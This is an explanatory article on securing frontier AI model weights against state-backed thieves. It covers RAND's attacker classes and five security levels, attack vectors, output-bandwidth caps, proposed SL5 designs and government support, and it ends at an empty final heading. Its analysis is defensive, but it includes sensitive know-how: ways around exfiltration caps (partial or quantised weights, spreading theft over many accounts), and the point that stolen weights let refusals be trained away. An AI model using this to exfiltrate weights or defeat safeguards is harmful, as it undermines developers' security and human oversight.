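# Securing frontier AI labs against state actors: the RAND report, proposals for government help and their critics

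## Model weights, their attackers and RAND's five security levels

An AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission or supervision. Companies that build frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable of their time, therefore have good reason to keep the weights secret. If such models come to matter for national security, the public also has a stake in that secrecy.

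Much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024; Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible thieves into five classes and defines five corresponding levels of security. Later work has kept the scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its name from RAND's highest level, and RAND's sequel on research secrets, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reuses the five attacker classes.

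### Why the weights

Besides its model weights, an AI company has other things worth stealing, such as its code, its training data and the architecture of its models (their structure before training begins). RAND singled out the weights partly because they are the product of everything spent on a model. Estimates from the time put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need the computing power, data and methods required to reproduce such a model, and pays only to run it. In 2024 that cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The thief also needs to know the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

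A thief can also get around the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the lead author, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the company cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's machines, and that further training can remove the refusals the company trained into it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a stolen weight file, which works at once, with algorithmic insights (the techniques for building better models), which help only a thief with the computers and engineers to apply them.

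RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to guard than most of what surrounds them. The files run to terabytes, so a defender has a better chance of noticing or blocking an unauthorised copy, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a company can keep the weights in a few places and let its staff use them through interfaces that resist copying. But customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, so the company cannot simply disconnect the machines that hold it.

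Two capable models, Meta's Llama and one from the French company Mistral, had already leaked by the time RAND published its report. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that neither case is very informative about security. Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked, and Mistral, by its chief executive's account, had shared its model quite openly with clients. RAND was concerned with companies that are trying to protect their weights from attackers.

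The study covers the theft, copying and mimicry of model weights. It excludes tampering with a model and misusing it through the developer's own online service. It also excludes models with openly released weights, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing, and it does not try to determine which models deserve protection. The study lists measures that AI companies can take themselves. RAND accepts that governments could do more to help, but leaves that help outside the study's scope.

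### Sources and attacker classes

RAND's evidence comes largely from interviews with 32 experts, although the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Another six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats (harm by people with legitimate access). Only six worked on information security in government national-security posts, where one would expect the best knowledge of what states can do. RAND also used several hundred written sources, from academic papers to press reports.

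The team first used this material to define five classes of attack, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). They classify operations rather than organisations. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 for the few targets they want most. Each class includes the abilities of every class below it, so a state operation can bribe an employee or send a fraudulent email as readily as a criminal can. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes in order. The table summarises Nevo and colleagues' definitions and lists a few of the measures that first appear at each level.

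| Attacker class | Scale of one operation, at most | Matching level | Some measures new at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1**: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, $1,000, no prior infrastructure or access | **SL1**: likely stops OC1 | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| **OC2**: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000, personal attack infrastructure | **SL2**: likely stops most of OC2 | Weights held only on servers, outside security reviews |
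| **OC3**: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer means but real access | **SL3**: likely stops OC3 | Insider-threat programme, copy-resistant interfaces, two independent security layers |
| **OC4**: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | **SL4**: likely stops most of OC4 | Confidential computing, four independent layers |
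| **OC5**: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, access built up over decades | **SL5**: could plausibly be claimed to stop most of OC5 | Completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, is hardware protection that keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a machine is processing it. OC3 groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees because RAND judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment, and many of the defences overlap. SL1 to SL4 "likely" stop their attackers, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim to do so, and RAND judged even that "currently not possible" in 2024.

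### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker might get closer to the weights, in nine categories. It included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts attested to cases that are not public.

Four of the categories cover ordinary digital security. Attackers run unauthorised code by exploiting software flaws, including zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the vendor and the security community. They steal or guess valid credentials. They undermine the system that controls access, or they bypass it, for instance by finding a forgotten, less protected copy of the data. A fifth category, specific to AI, covers weaknesses in machine-learning software and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers, including distillation,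 which means training a second model on the first one's outputs.

The other four reach beyond ordinary hacking:

- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or the crossing of an air gap (the complete separation of a network from outside networks);
- physical access, which ranges from a planted device to a military takeover of the building;
- attacks on the supply chain;
- human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and the like.

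The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, shows what a supply-chain attack can do. SolarWinds sells software that businesses use to manage their networks. Attackers, by most estimates a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company and hid a backdoor in its software updates. As Nevo recounted to Rodriguez and Harris, 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates. The attackers then singled out more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. In an older case, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. RAND notes that this gave them the classified information of dozens of countries over many decades.

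Strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee, so the benchmarks for each level cover hardware, buildings, staff and suppliers.

### From scores to levels

Nevo and colleagues score the feasibility of every vector for every attacker class from 1 to 5. Each score covers a band of 20 percentage points in the chance of success, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. The scores apply to a single operation by the most capable kind of attacker in the class against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, Nevo and colleagues assume that the target has that defence. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker materially closer to the weights, even if the attacker does not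 obtain them. The scores therefore do not estimate how likely a given state is to steal a given AI company's weights.

RAND uses the scores to introduce measures against each attack vector at the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 on it. Phishing and other deceptions of employees score 3 even for amateurs, so countermeasures begin at SL1 with multifactor login, and SL2 adds hardware keys that resist phishing. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's physical traces, such as its power use or the noise it makes, score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. Protection against the simplest side-channel attacks therefore begins at SL4, and SL5 adds more advanced protection. RAND adjusted the resulting benchmarks in further rounds with experts, partly to provide several layers of defence in case one fails.

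*Securing AI Model Weights* counts eight attack vectors that are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so measures against them first become necessary at SL4 or SL5. Its table of scores shows nine. Eight become feasible at OC4: side-channel attacks, deliberate backdoors in access-control products, extraction of weights through queries, evasion of physical access controls, penetration of protected hardware, armed break-ins, planted job candidates and attacks that use leverage over the organisation. Military takeover becomes feasible only at OC5. A company concerned mainly with criminals could reasonably have planned for none of these.

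"Out of reach" is a loose description, though, since a score of 1 allows for anything up to one success in five. The authors themselves warn that many attempts raise the odds that one gets through. Suppose that a single operation succeeds with probability 5 percent, well inside the lowest band, and that attackers mount 30 independent operations. The probability that all of them fail is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, and the probability of at least one success is

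1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79,

about 79 percent. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from RAND's data. The assumption of independence is also generous to the arithmetic, because a defender who catches the first attempt may close the gap that the next twenty-nine would have used. Still, a defence that nearly always holds against one operation may not hold against a state that keeps trying.

The same arithmetic applies to staff. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris's listeners to imagine a company that gives 50 employees full access to its weights and is 98 percent sure that each is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or roughly 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-in-three chance of a leak.

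### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores are rough summaries of expert opinion, not measurements. RAND asked experts for initial estimates, showed them draft scores in later rounds and then brought them together in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave remarks or ranges instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" rather than as averages. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise. Showing experts the draft scores may have pulled their opinions towards those scores, although RAND urged them to concentrate on the ones they thought were wrong.

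RAND's 2024 scores for the weakest attackers are probably now too low. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to a set of hacking exercises that people had attempted with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Participants had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours. The coding agent Claude Code, running models available in April 2026, solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total and with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. RAND's OC1 attacker has several days and $1,000. The exercises had no defender watching, and defenders can use AI too, so the result does not translate directly into new scores.

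The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5. They largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but differed widely over physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, where states have the greatest advantage. On AI-specific attack vectors, most agreed only that nobody could be confident. The public record is of limited help. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

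Opinions on what SL4 and SL5 require also ranged widely, from the view that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that known breaches rule out the claim that standard industry practice is enough, and that the fatalist view "slightly overstates it", because states are known to have sought some secrets and failed to get them. Between those views, Nevo saw "huge uncertainty" about what a working company would have to do.

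## RAND's case that labs cannot yet stop a top state operation

RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" applies to systems that customers can reach online, protected by security that a company can buy or copy from its peers. RAND writes that it is "not currently feasible to defend an internet-connected system" against a capable and determined state "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". It left out of SL5 the measures that need novel research or may not be feasible, so reaching that level in 2024 mostly required engineering that nobody had yet done. RAND also expected companies to need help from the national-security community to put all the SL5 measures in place.

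RAND first points to the resources of state attackers. It cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an FBI director's remark implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. Such states have already paid for their tools and access, so one more operation costs them far less than the market price of a software flaw would suggest. Organisations that spend heavily on security, including US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, have still suffered severe breaches.

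The usual security standards also do not fit an AI company's equipment well. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compared the most widely used standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. Most traffic in such a centre runs between its own machines, in volumes that ordinary inspection tools may not be able to handle. The standards also do not cover checkpoints well enough. These are copies of the model that a company saves during training so that it can resume after a failure, and anyone who steals one has the model as it stood at that point.

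### What the three upper levels add

**SL3** deals with insiders, and with outsiders who have taken over an insider's account. Even authorised staff can no longer read the weight file directly, but RAND suggests several ways for them to work with it. They can use interfaces that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns only text. They can run any code on a machine with a cap on its total output, for example 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Or they can work freely in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code under a cap, 50 use the isolated room and 20 make copies of the weights.

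Certifying an interface requires more than checking that it does not copy the weights file. If a function returns one weight at a time, an engineer can call it repeatedly until they have extracted the whole model.

**SL4** relies on hardware instead of software at the critical points. The weights stay inside protected setups, which can range from one device to a data centre. Every outside connection passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. Physical limits, such as low-bandwidth cables, cap the combined output of all connections. RAND suggests a cap of 5 percent of the weights' size per year, but says the right figure needs more research.

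In confidential computing, a sealed-off part of the chip generates the decryption key and never releases it. That part runs only audited code, which outputs nothing except the model's answers. RAND also wanted this protection to withstand physical attack, which the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not. Under SL4, the company also delays edits to the interface code by at least 24 hours so that colleagues can spot malicious ones. It expands its security team to about 100 people and lets that team veto product decisions.

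SL5 allows two places for the weights. One is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave it per month, and several people must approve each transfer. The other is a new kind of hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device like those that website certificate authorities use to store their most sensitive keys. The new device would hold an entire model and let users run or fine-tune it, but would have no way to output the weights. RAND expected all production use to depend on such devices but knew of none in existence. Without them, a company could keep its training and research on an isolated network, but not the model it sells.

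The rest of SL5 resembles the protection of top-secret government information. Armed guards watch the site, nobody works with the system alone, and staff inspect every device in the isolated network about once a week for drill holes or swapped cables. Engineers formally verify the critical hardware by proving mathematically that its design meets its specification.

RAND calls a security layer independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed. If an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent for the two layers of SL3, about 6 percent for the four of SL4 and about 0.4 percent for the eight of SL5. These figures are illustrative, and they don't apply if one bribed administrator can switch off several layers at once.

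### How much an output limit helps

The cap on output is the easiest of these measures to quantify. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that weights are such large files that a strict enough limit could stop an attacker from getting them out, even with complete control of the servers. Rinberg, a co-author of later research on the method, reports that Anthropic has adopted such limits.

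Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, put the weights of GPT-4 at 2 terabytes, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time needed to send them out is the size divided by the speed of the connection. At 1 gigabit per second,

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second the same transfer takes a thousand times as long, about 185 days. In practice a thief would need longer still, because customers use the same connection and would notice if the theft crowded them out.

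But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the size if the company stores 16. For some architectures, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the part worth stealing is at most a tenth of the file. The table applies these reductions to the 2-terabyte example.

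| What the thief needs | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At RAND's suggested SL4 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| A quarter (500 gigabytes) | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| A tenth (200 gigabytes) | 27 minutes | 19 days | 2 years |

The SL4 cap leaves very little bandwidth for customers, though it looks strong in the last column. Five percent of 2 terabytes per year is about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly 500 English words a second for all users together. A popular chatbot produces far more than that, so its developer would have to run many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. An attacker inside several of them could take a different part of the weights from each.

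The looser caps at SL3 have a similar weakness. In RAND's example, 50 researchers are each allowed to take out 1 gigabyte a month. Together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year, so the quota protects much less once an attacker controls many accounts.

A bandwidth cap cannot prevent every theft. A person can carry a drive out of the building, and distillation uses the model's ordinary answers, which the company sends out on purpose. Algorithmic insights are small enough to pass under any cap; Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, noted that one may amount to a couple of lines of code. A cap also does not stop an intruder from sabotaging the model or using it where it is. It works only while the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state in their draft standard.

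### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. In general, the most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. However, the experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step.

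These disputes underlie the wider disagreement over SL4 and SL5. RAND's own scores are evidence against the view of the experts who considered SL3 sufficient. RAND scores planting a job candidate at 1 for the criminals and insiders of OC3 but 5 for the top states of OC5, so a company that stops at SL3 has not prepared for an attack that those states can probably carry out.

The experts who thought an OC5 operation unstoppable are harder to answer. A sceptic can argue that if the CIA could not keep its own hacking tools secret, no AI company will keep its weights, and that state-proof security does not exist. RAND concedes part of this by defining SL5 to cover only *most* top-priority operations. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, made a similar case in the 2025 talk, saying that even if the work comes late, companies can make attacks much more expensive. This matters because even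 the most capable states can mount only a few OC5 operations. It helps less once a state has decided that a particular model is worth one of them, because the thief needs to succeed only once and the company cannot take the copy back.

### Two designs from 2026

Since RAND's first report, two groups have tried to work out what an SL5 system would look like. One is the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its standard, in which they assume an OC5 attacker, as RAND does.

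They are intended mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn a growing share of its money from the research its models do internally rather than from selling access to them, so it could afford to take its best model offline. RAND's 2024 study had assumed a commercial developer could not do this.

The design's outer zone is an air-gapped network for development, training and internal use. It may connect several sites, but all traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers so that one flaw does not defeat both. The inner zone, within this network, consists of weight enclaves, the only places where programs can access the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen there, as does research on its internal workings. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware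 limits how fast data can leave.

To save bandwidth, a company can process results before they cross the boundary, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. It can also have the protected model plan an experiment and let weaker models in the outer zone carry it out. Each enclave must fit in a single building, and larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites, at least with current methods.

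Secure buildings and new chip features take years, so version 0.1 focuses on work that companies must start early. The task force wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The timetable doesn't commit any company to doing so.

Several parts of the design depend on things that do not yet exist. The draft calls for AI chips that can shut out the rest of the machine by themselves, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory. Manufacturers do not promise that their confidential computing will withstand physical attack. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an adversary has doctored. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the state.

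The second design comes with a more optimistic assessment from RAND itself. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities for inference, which means running models that are already trained, and concludes that operators can build them today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Engineers would formally verify the protocols that carry data between the parts.

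This is consistent with RAND's 2024 claim of "currently not possible", which was about internet-connected systems with off-the-shelf security. The new facilities instead have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. Comer and Young (2026) describe a very similar design in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. It uses custom equipment and no networking, keeps as few people on site as possible, and provides a service that runs intermittently and tolerates delays. Comer works at RAND, and the pair's conclusion that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside" agrees with what RAND said about standard practice in 2024.

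The August report therefore narrows the 2024 claim without reversing it. A government could keep a finished model in such a facility for intelligence work or emergencies, two of the uses RAND recommends, but a company could not train its next model there or serve millions of customers from it. The SL5 Task Force's design covers training, but it has no publicly accessible parts either, so the problem of securing a commercial service, which was central to RAND's original concern, remains unsolved. The claim that operators can build these facilities today rests on engineering analysis, and RAND recommends beginning detailed design and prototyping next.

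### Where the companies stand

The leading companies are still well short of these designs. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies rated at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as the source of the rating, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers reached it.

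Earlier estimates were similar. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put them at roughly SL3. These are informal judgements by different people, so they cannot show whether security improved over time, but they agree that no leading company has reached SL4 as a whole. That leaves the companies exposed to leading states' routine operations as well as their rare top-priority ones.

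A single rating also hides some differences between a company's security measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 as including two measures that RAND places at SL4 or close to it. Anthropic allowed only approved programs to run, and it limited outgoing bandwidth, although it enforced the limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. A company can thus exceed SL3 on some measures and fall short of it on others, and it reaches one of RAND's levels only if it also has every measure from the levels below.

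The known incidents are less serious than the theft of a frontier model. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed information about its unreleased model Mythos Preview, and then the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview itself through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The group could use the model but did not have its weights.

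None of these cases is a known theft of weights by a state, but that is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. One reason is the secrecy that RAND's national-security interviewees described. Another is that, according to RAND, most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years. A state that copied a model in 2025 would have good reason to keep it secret, and the lab might still not know.

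## Proposals for government help in securing the labs

RAND left open what the government should do to help companies reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since gone through the work agency by agency, and other groups have suggested measures ranging from a shared security standard to a national AI project. The proposals overlap a good deal on technical help but differ more on how to get companies to accept the cost.

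### Why companies may spend too little

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued in early 2025 that a market failure justifies government involvement. A company must pay to protect its models, but the public would bear much of the loss if a foreign state stole a powerful one and used it against the United States. A company that alone spends heavily on keeping out Chinese state hackers also risks falling behind its US competitors. Companies therefore protect their models less than the public would want, even if their managers take the threat seriously.

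An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a security programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the company $4 billion and everyone else $40 billion. On average, the programme saves the company

0.1 × $4 billion = $0.4 billion,

and the country as a whole

0.1 × $44 billion = $4.4 billion.

The country gains far more than the programme costs, but a company that pays for it loses $0.6 billion, and more if its rivals pull ahead in the meantime.

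The argument combines two problems with different remedies. A rule that binds every US developer would end the disadvantage of acting alone, at least against domestic rivals. But each company in the example would still be $0.6 billion worse off, so it would have a reason to do the minimum. Nevo describes a case in which an adversary plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which would cost the company almost nothing because its peacetime profits wouldn't suffer.

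How far companies underinvest is harder to establish. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites a former OpenAI researcher's guess that the company's leaders expected a light punishment at most for poor security, but feared losing the race if they improved it.

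The labs' slow progress also seems to reflect low priority more than a technical barrier. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues estimate in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that, with private investment, a lab can reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years. Two and a half years after RAND published the levels, reviewers reportedly still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. However, the estimates are rough, and the companies may have started late.

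Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take at least five years and active government support. RAND did not think a company could reach SL5 alone. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), the company's framework for managing the risks of its models, uses that finding in separating what Anthropic commits to alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is a fair use of the finding, but the finding would be a poor reason to put off SL4.

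### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposes that the federal government designate "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. One such cluster would be about 50 times larger than the biggest of early 2025 and would need the output of several nuclear power plants. The government would find suitable land, such as federal property or the sites of retiring coal plants, shorten environmental reviews and help finance new power stations. It could also use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to give priority to orders for turbines and transformers. In return, the companies that build, run and use the data centres would have to invest in security against the most sophisticated attackers.

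Cheap electricity would be a weak incentive. IFP estimates that a data centre built around Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $11,250 per chip per year and the electricity about $550, so even free power would save less than 5 percent of the total. Getting power sooner would be worth more, because a new transmission line takes ten years on average and a company wants its expensive chips running around the clock.

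For the security commitments, IFP would start from existing standards. Several of them protect sensitive but unclassified government information:

- Level 3 of the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors;
- the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services;
- SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The rest cover access control, secure software development and hardware that handles sensitive data. IFP considers them a useful baseline, but incomplete and not well targeted at the most sophisticated attacks on AI data centres. FAI's gap analysis supports this view.

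IFP therefore also wants direct help from the state. The Energy and Defense Departments would advise on the design of secure data centres, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would help identify the threats and test the designs. The FBI and other agencies would screen staff with sensitive access and watch for insider threats. Intelligence agencies would track and guard shipments and inspect devices before they enter a data centre. A government team would regularly attack the sites with the most sophisticated methods known.

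In 2026 IFP made another proposal, which does not depend on the zones. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model able to do AI research by itself would be a prime target, because a thief could use it to build its successors. They recommend that defence and intelligence agencies agree with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI centre, on guidelines for SL4 and SL5, and then build a prototype cluster. Companies could move a model there if it turned out to need much better protection than they could give it.

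Fist and colleagues cite RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. Both would only run models that have already been trained. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. Fist and colleagues also want the FBI, NSA and CIA to strengthen the companies' counterintelligence, including through operations that track and mislead industrial spies.

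### Other ways to help

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on 21 experts and puts more weight on sharing information. It recommends that companies report break-ins and near misses, and that governments share declassified intelligence in return. It cites the 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company did not report to the authorities because it believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. A government with access to more intelligence might have judged differently. The paper also recommends that governments map which data-centre components come from China and move their production elsewhere.

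FAI asks for less. It would use NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems, with a supplement for AI training. Until a dedicated standard exists, operators would protect checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems and isolate the networks that manage the hardware. This could begin soon, but FAI's near-term measures include no funding or access to intelligence for companies.

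Gekker and colleagues propose that the government share the cost of security, promise to buy from companies that reach a verified security level, or provide facilities that several companies can use. They suggest starting with the Energy Department's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing to AI labs and could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

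Harris and Harris consider the most far-reaching option, a government-backed project to develop superintelligence. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading US lab. Insiders told them that states were regularly stealing model weights. These allegations rest largely on anonymous testimony, and parts of their report are redacted.

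A national project would largely remove the market failure, because the state would be paying for its own security, but the technical problems would remain. Harris and Harris warn that a project built with today's supply chain could bring compromised Chinese components into its data centres. It would also need strong oversight, since it would concentrate so much power. Harris and Harris recommend many of their security measures whether or not the project goes ahead.

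The table compares the proposals by instrument.

| Instrument | Among those proposing it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence and counterintelligence | IFP, Nevo, IAPS, Gekker and colleagues | State |
| Government-grade personnel screening | IFP, Nevo, Gekker and colleagues | State |
| Attack tests with state methods | IFP, Nevo, Gekker and colleagues | State |
| Threat of sanctions against thieves | Gekker and colleagues | State |
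| Incident reporting | IAPS, Gekker and colleagues | A rule or voluntary agreement |
| AI data-centre standard | IAPS, FAI, Fist and colleagues | Expertise; a rule to make it binding |
| Supply-chain mapping | IAPS, Nevo | Suppliers' cooperation or a rule |
| Secure facilities | Nevo, Fist and colleagues, Gekker and colleagues | Mostly money; state protection at SL5 |

### What only a state can supply

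AI companies cannot grant security clearances. To grant one, the government investigates a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, and lying to the investigators can be a crime. Employers usually check little more than criminal records and past jobs. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a full clearance. Nevo notes that even this screening may require changes to employment law, and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.

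Clearances also determine who can read classified intelligence. A warning that a foreign service has targeted a supplier is of little use to a lab if nobody there is cleared to read it. Brianna Rosen, a researcher on technology and national security, has called for access to classified assessments, which only the government can grant. IAPS has proposed declassifying some of the intelligence, which would let more people read it, but agencies would have to leave out whatever might reveal their sources.

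To deter theft, Gekker and colleagues want the United States to decide in advance how it would respond if a model were stolen, for example with sanctions. They acknowledge that the government can usually identify an attacker but often cannot prove it in public, and that declaring certain models strategic assets shows adversaries what is worth stealing.

Much of the rest requires funding or regulation. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks the labs should be required to do more. Such a requirement makes most sense for SL3 and SL4, which companies can reach themselves. Requiring SL5 would achieve little until the government provided the help labs need to reach it. Even with that help, labs could still be breached, as US intelligence agencies have been.

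### Would the bargain hold?

The deal IFP proposes would bind only companies that want the government's help. In the hypothetical example above, the aid would have to be worth at least $0.6 billion to the company, plus whatever it expected to lose to its rivals. A developer that already has land, permits and power would gain little from a zone and could refuse the conditions. A developer that found the conditions too strict might build in the Gulf states, which offer cheap energy and capital, although US export controls limit how many advanced chips it could take there.

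The government's bargaining position has changed since IFP wrote. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts (Data Center Frontier, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). If a company can get a fast permit this way without new security duties, it has less reason to build in a zone. Local opposition, however, would make a federal route around such obstacles more useful in 2026 than in early 2025. Fist and colleagues report that New York has paused permits for very large data centres and that Texas has halted new grid approvals pending an audit.

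Another gap is that securing the training site would not secure every copy of the model. IFP expects companies to train models wherever power is available but to serve them from data centres closer to customers. A company could then train a model in a well-defended zone and copy the weights to less secure sites, which a thief would target instead. To prevent this, the security commitments would have to cover every copy of the weights.

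Someone would also have to check that the labs comply. IFP cites the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories and lets the Commerce Department demand reports and take money back from companies that break their conditions. This works for loans and grants, but a permit is harder to take back once a power station is running. IFP also suggests releasing energy loans in stages as projects reach agreed benchmarks, and the government could make security one of them. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, perhaps under a joint board of government and industry. The board would need inspectors who can test whether defences would hold against a state, and many people with that skill work for the intelligence agencies or for firms that sell services to the labs.

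### What the US government has done

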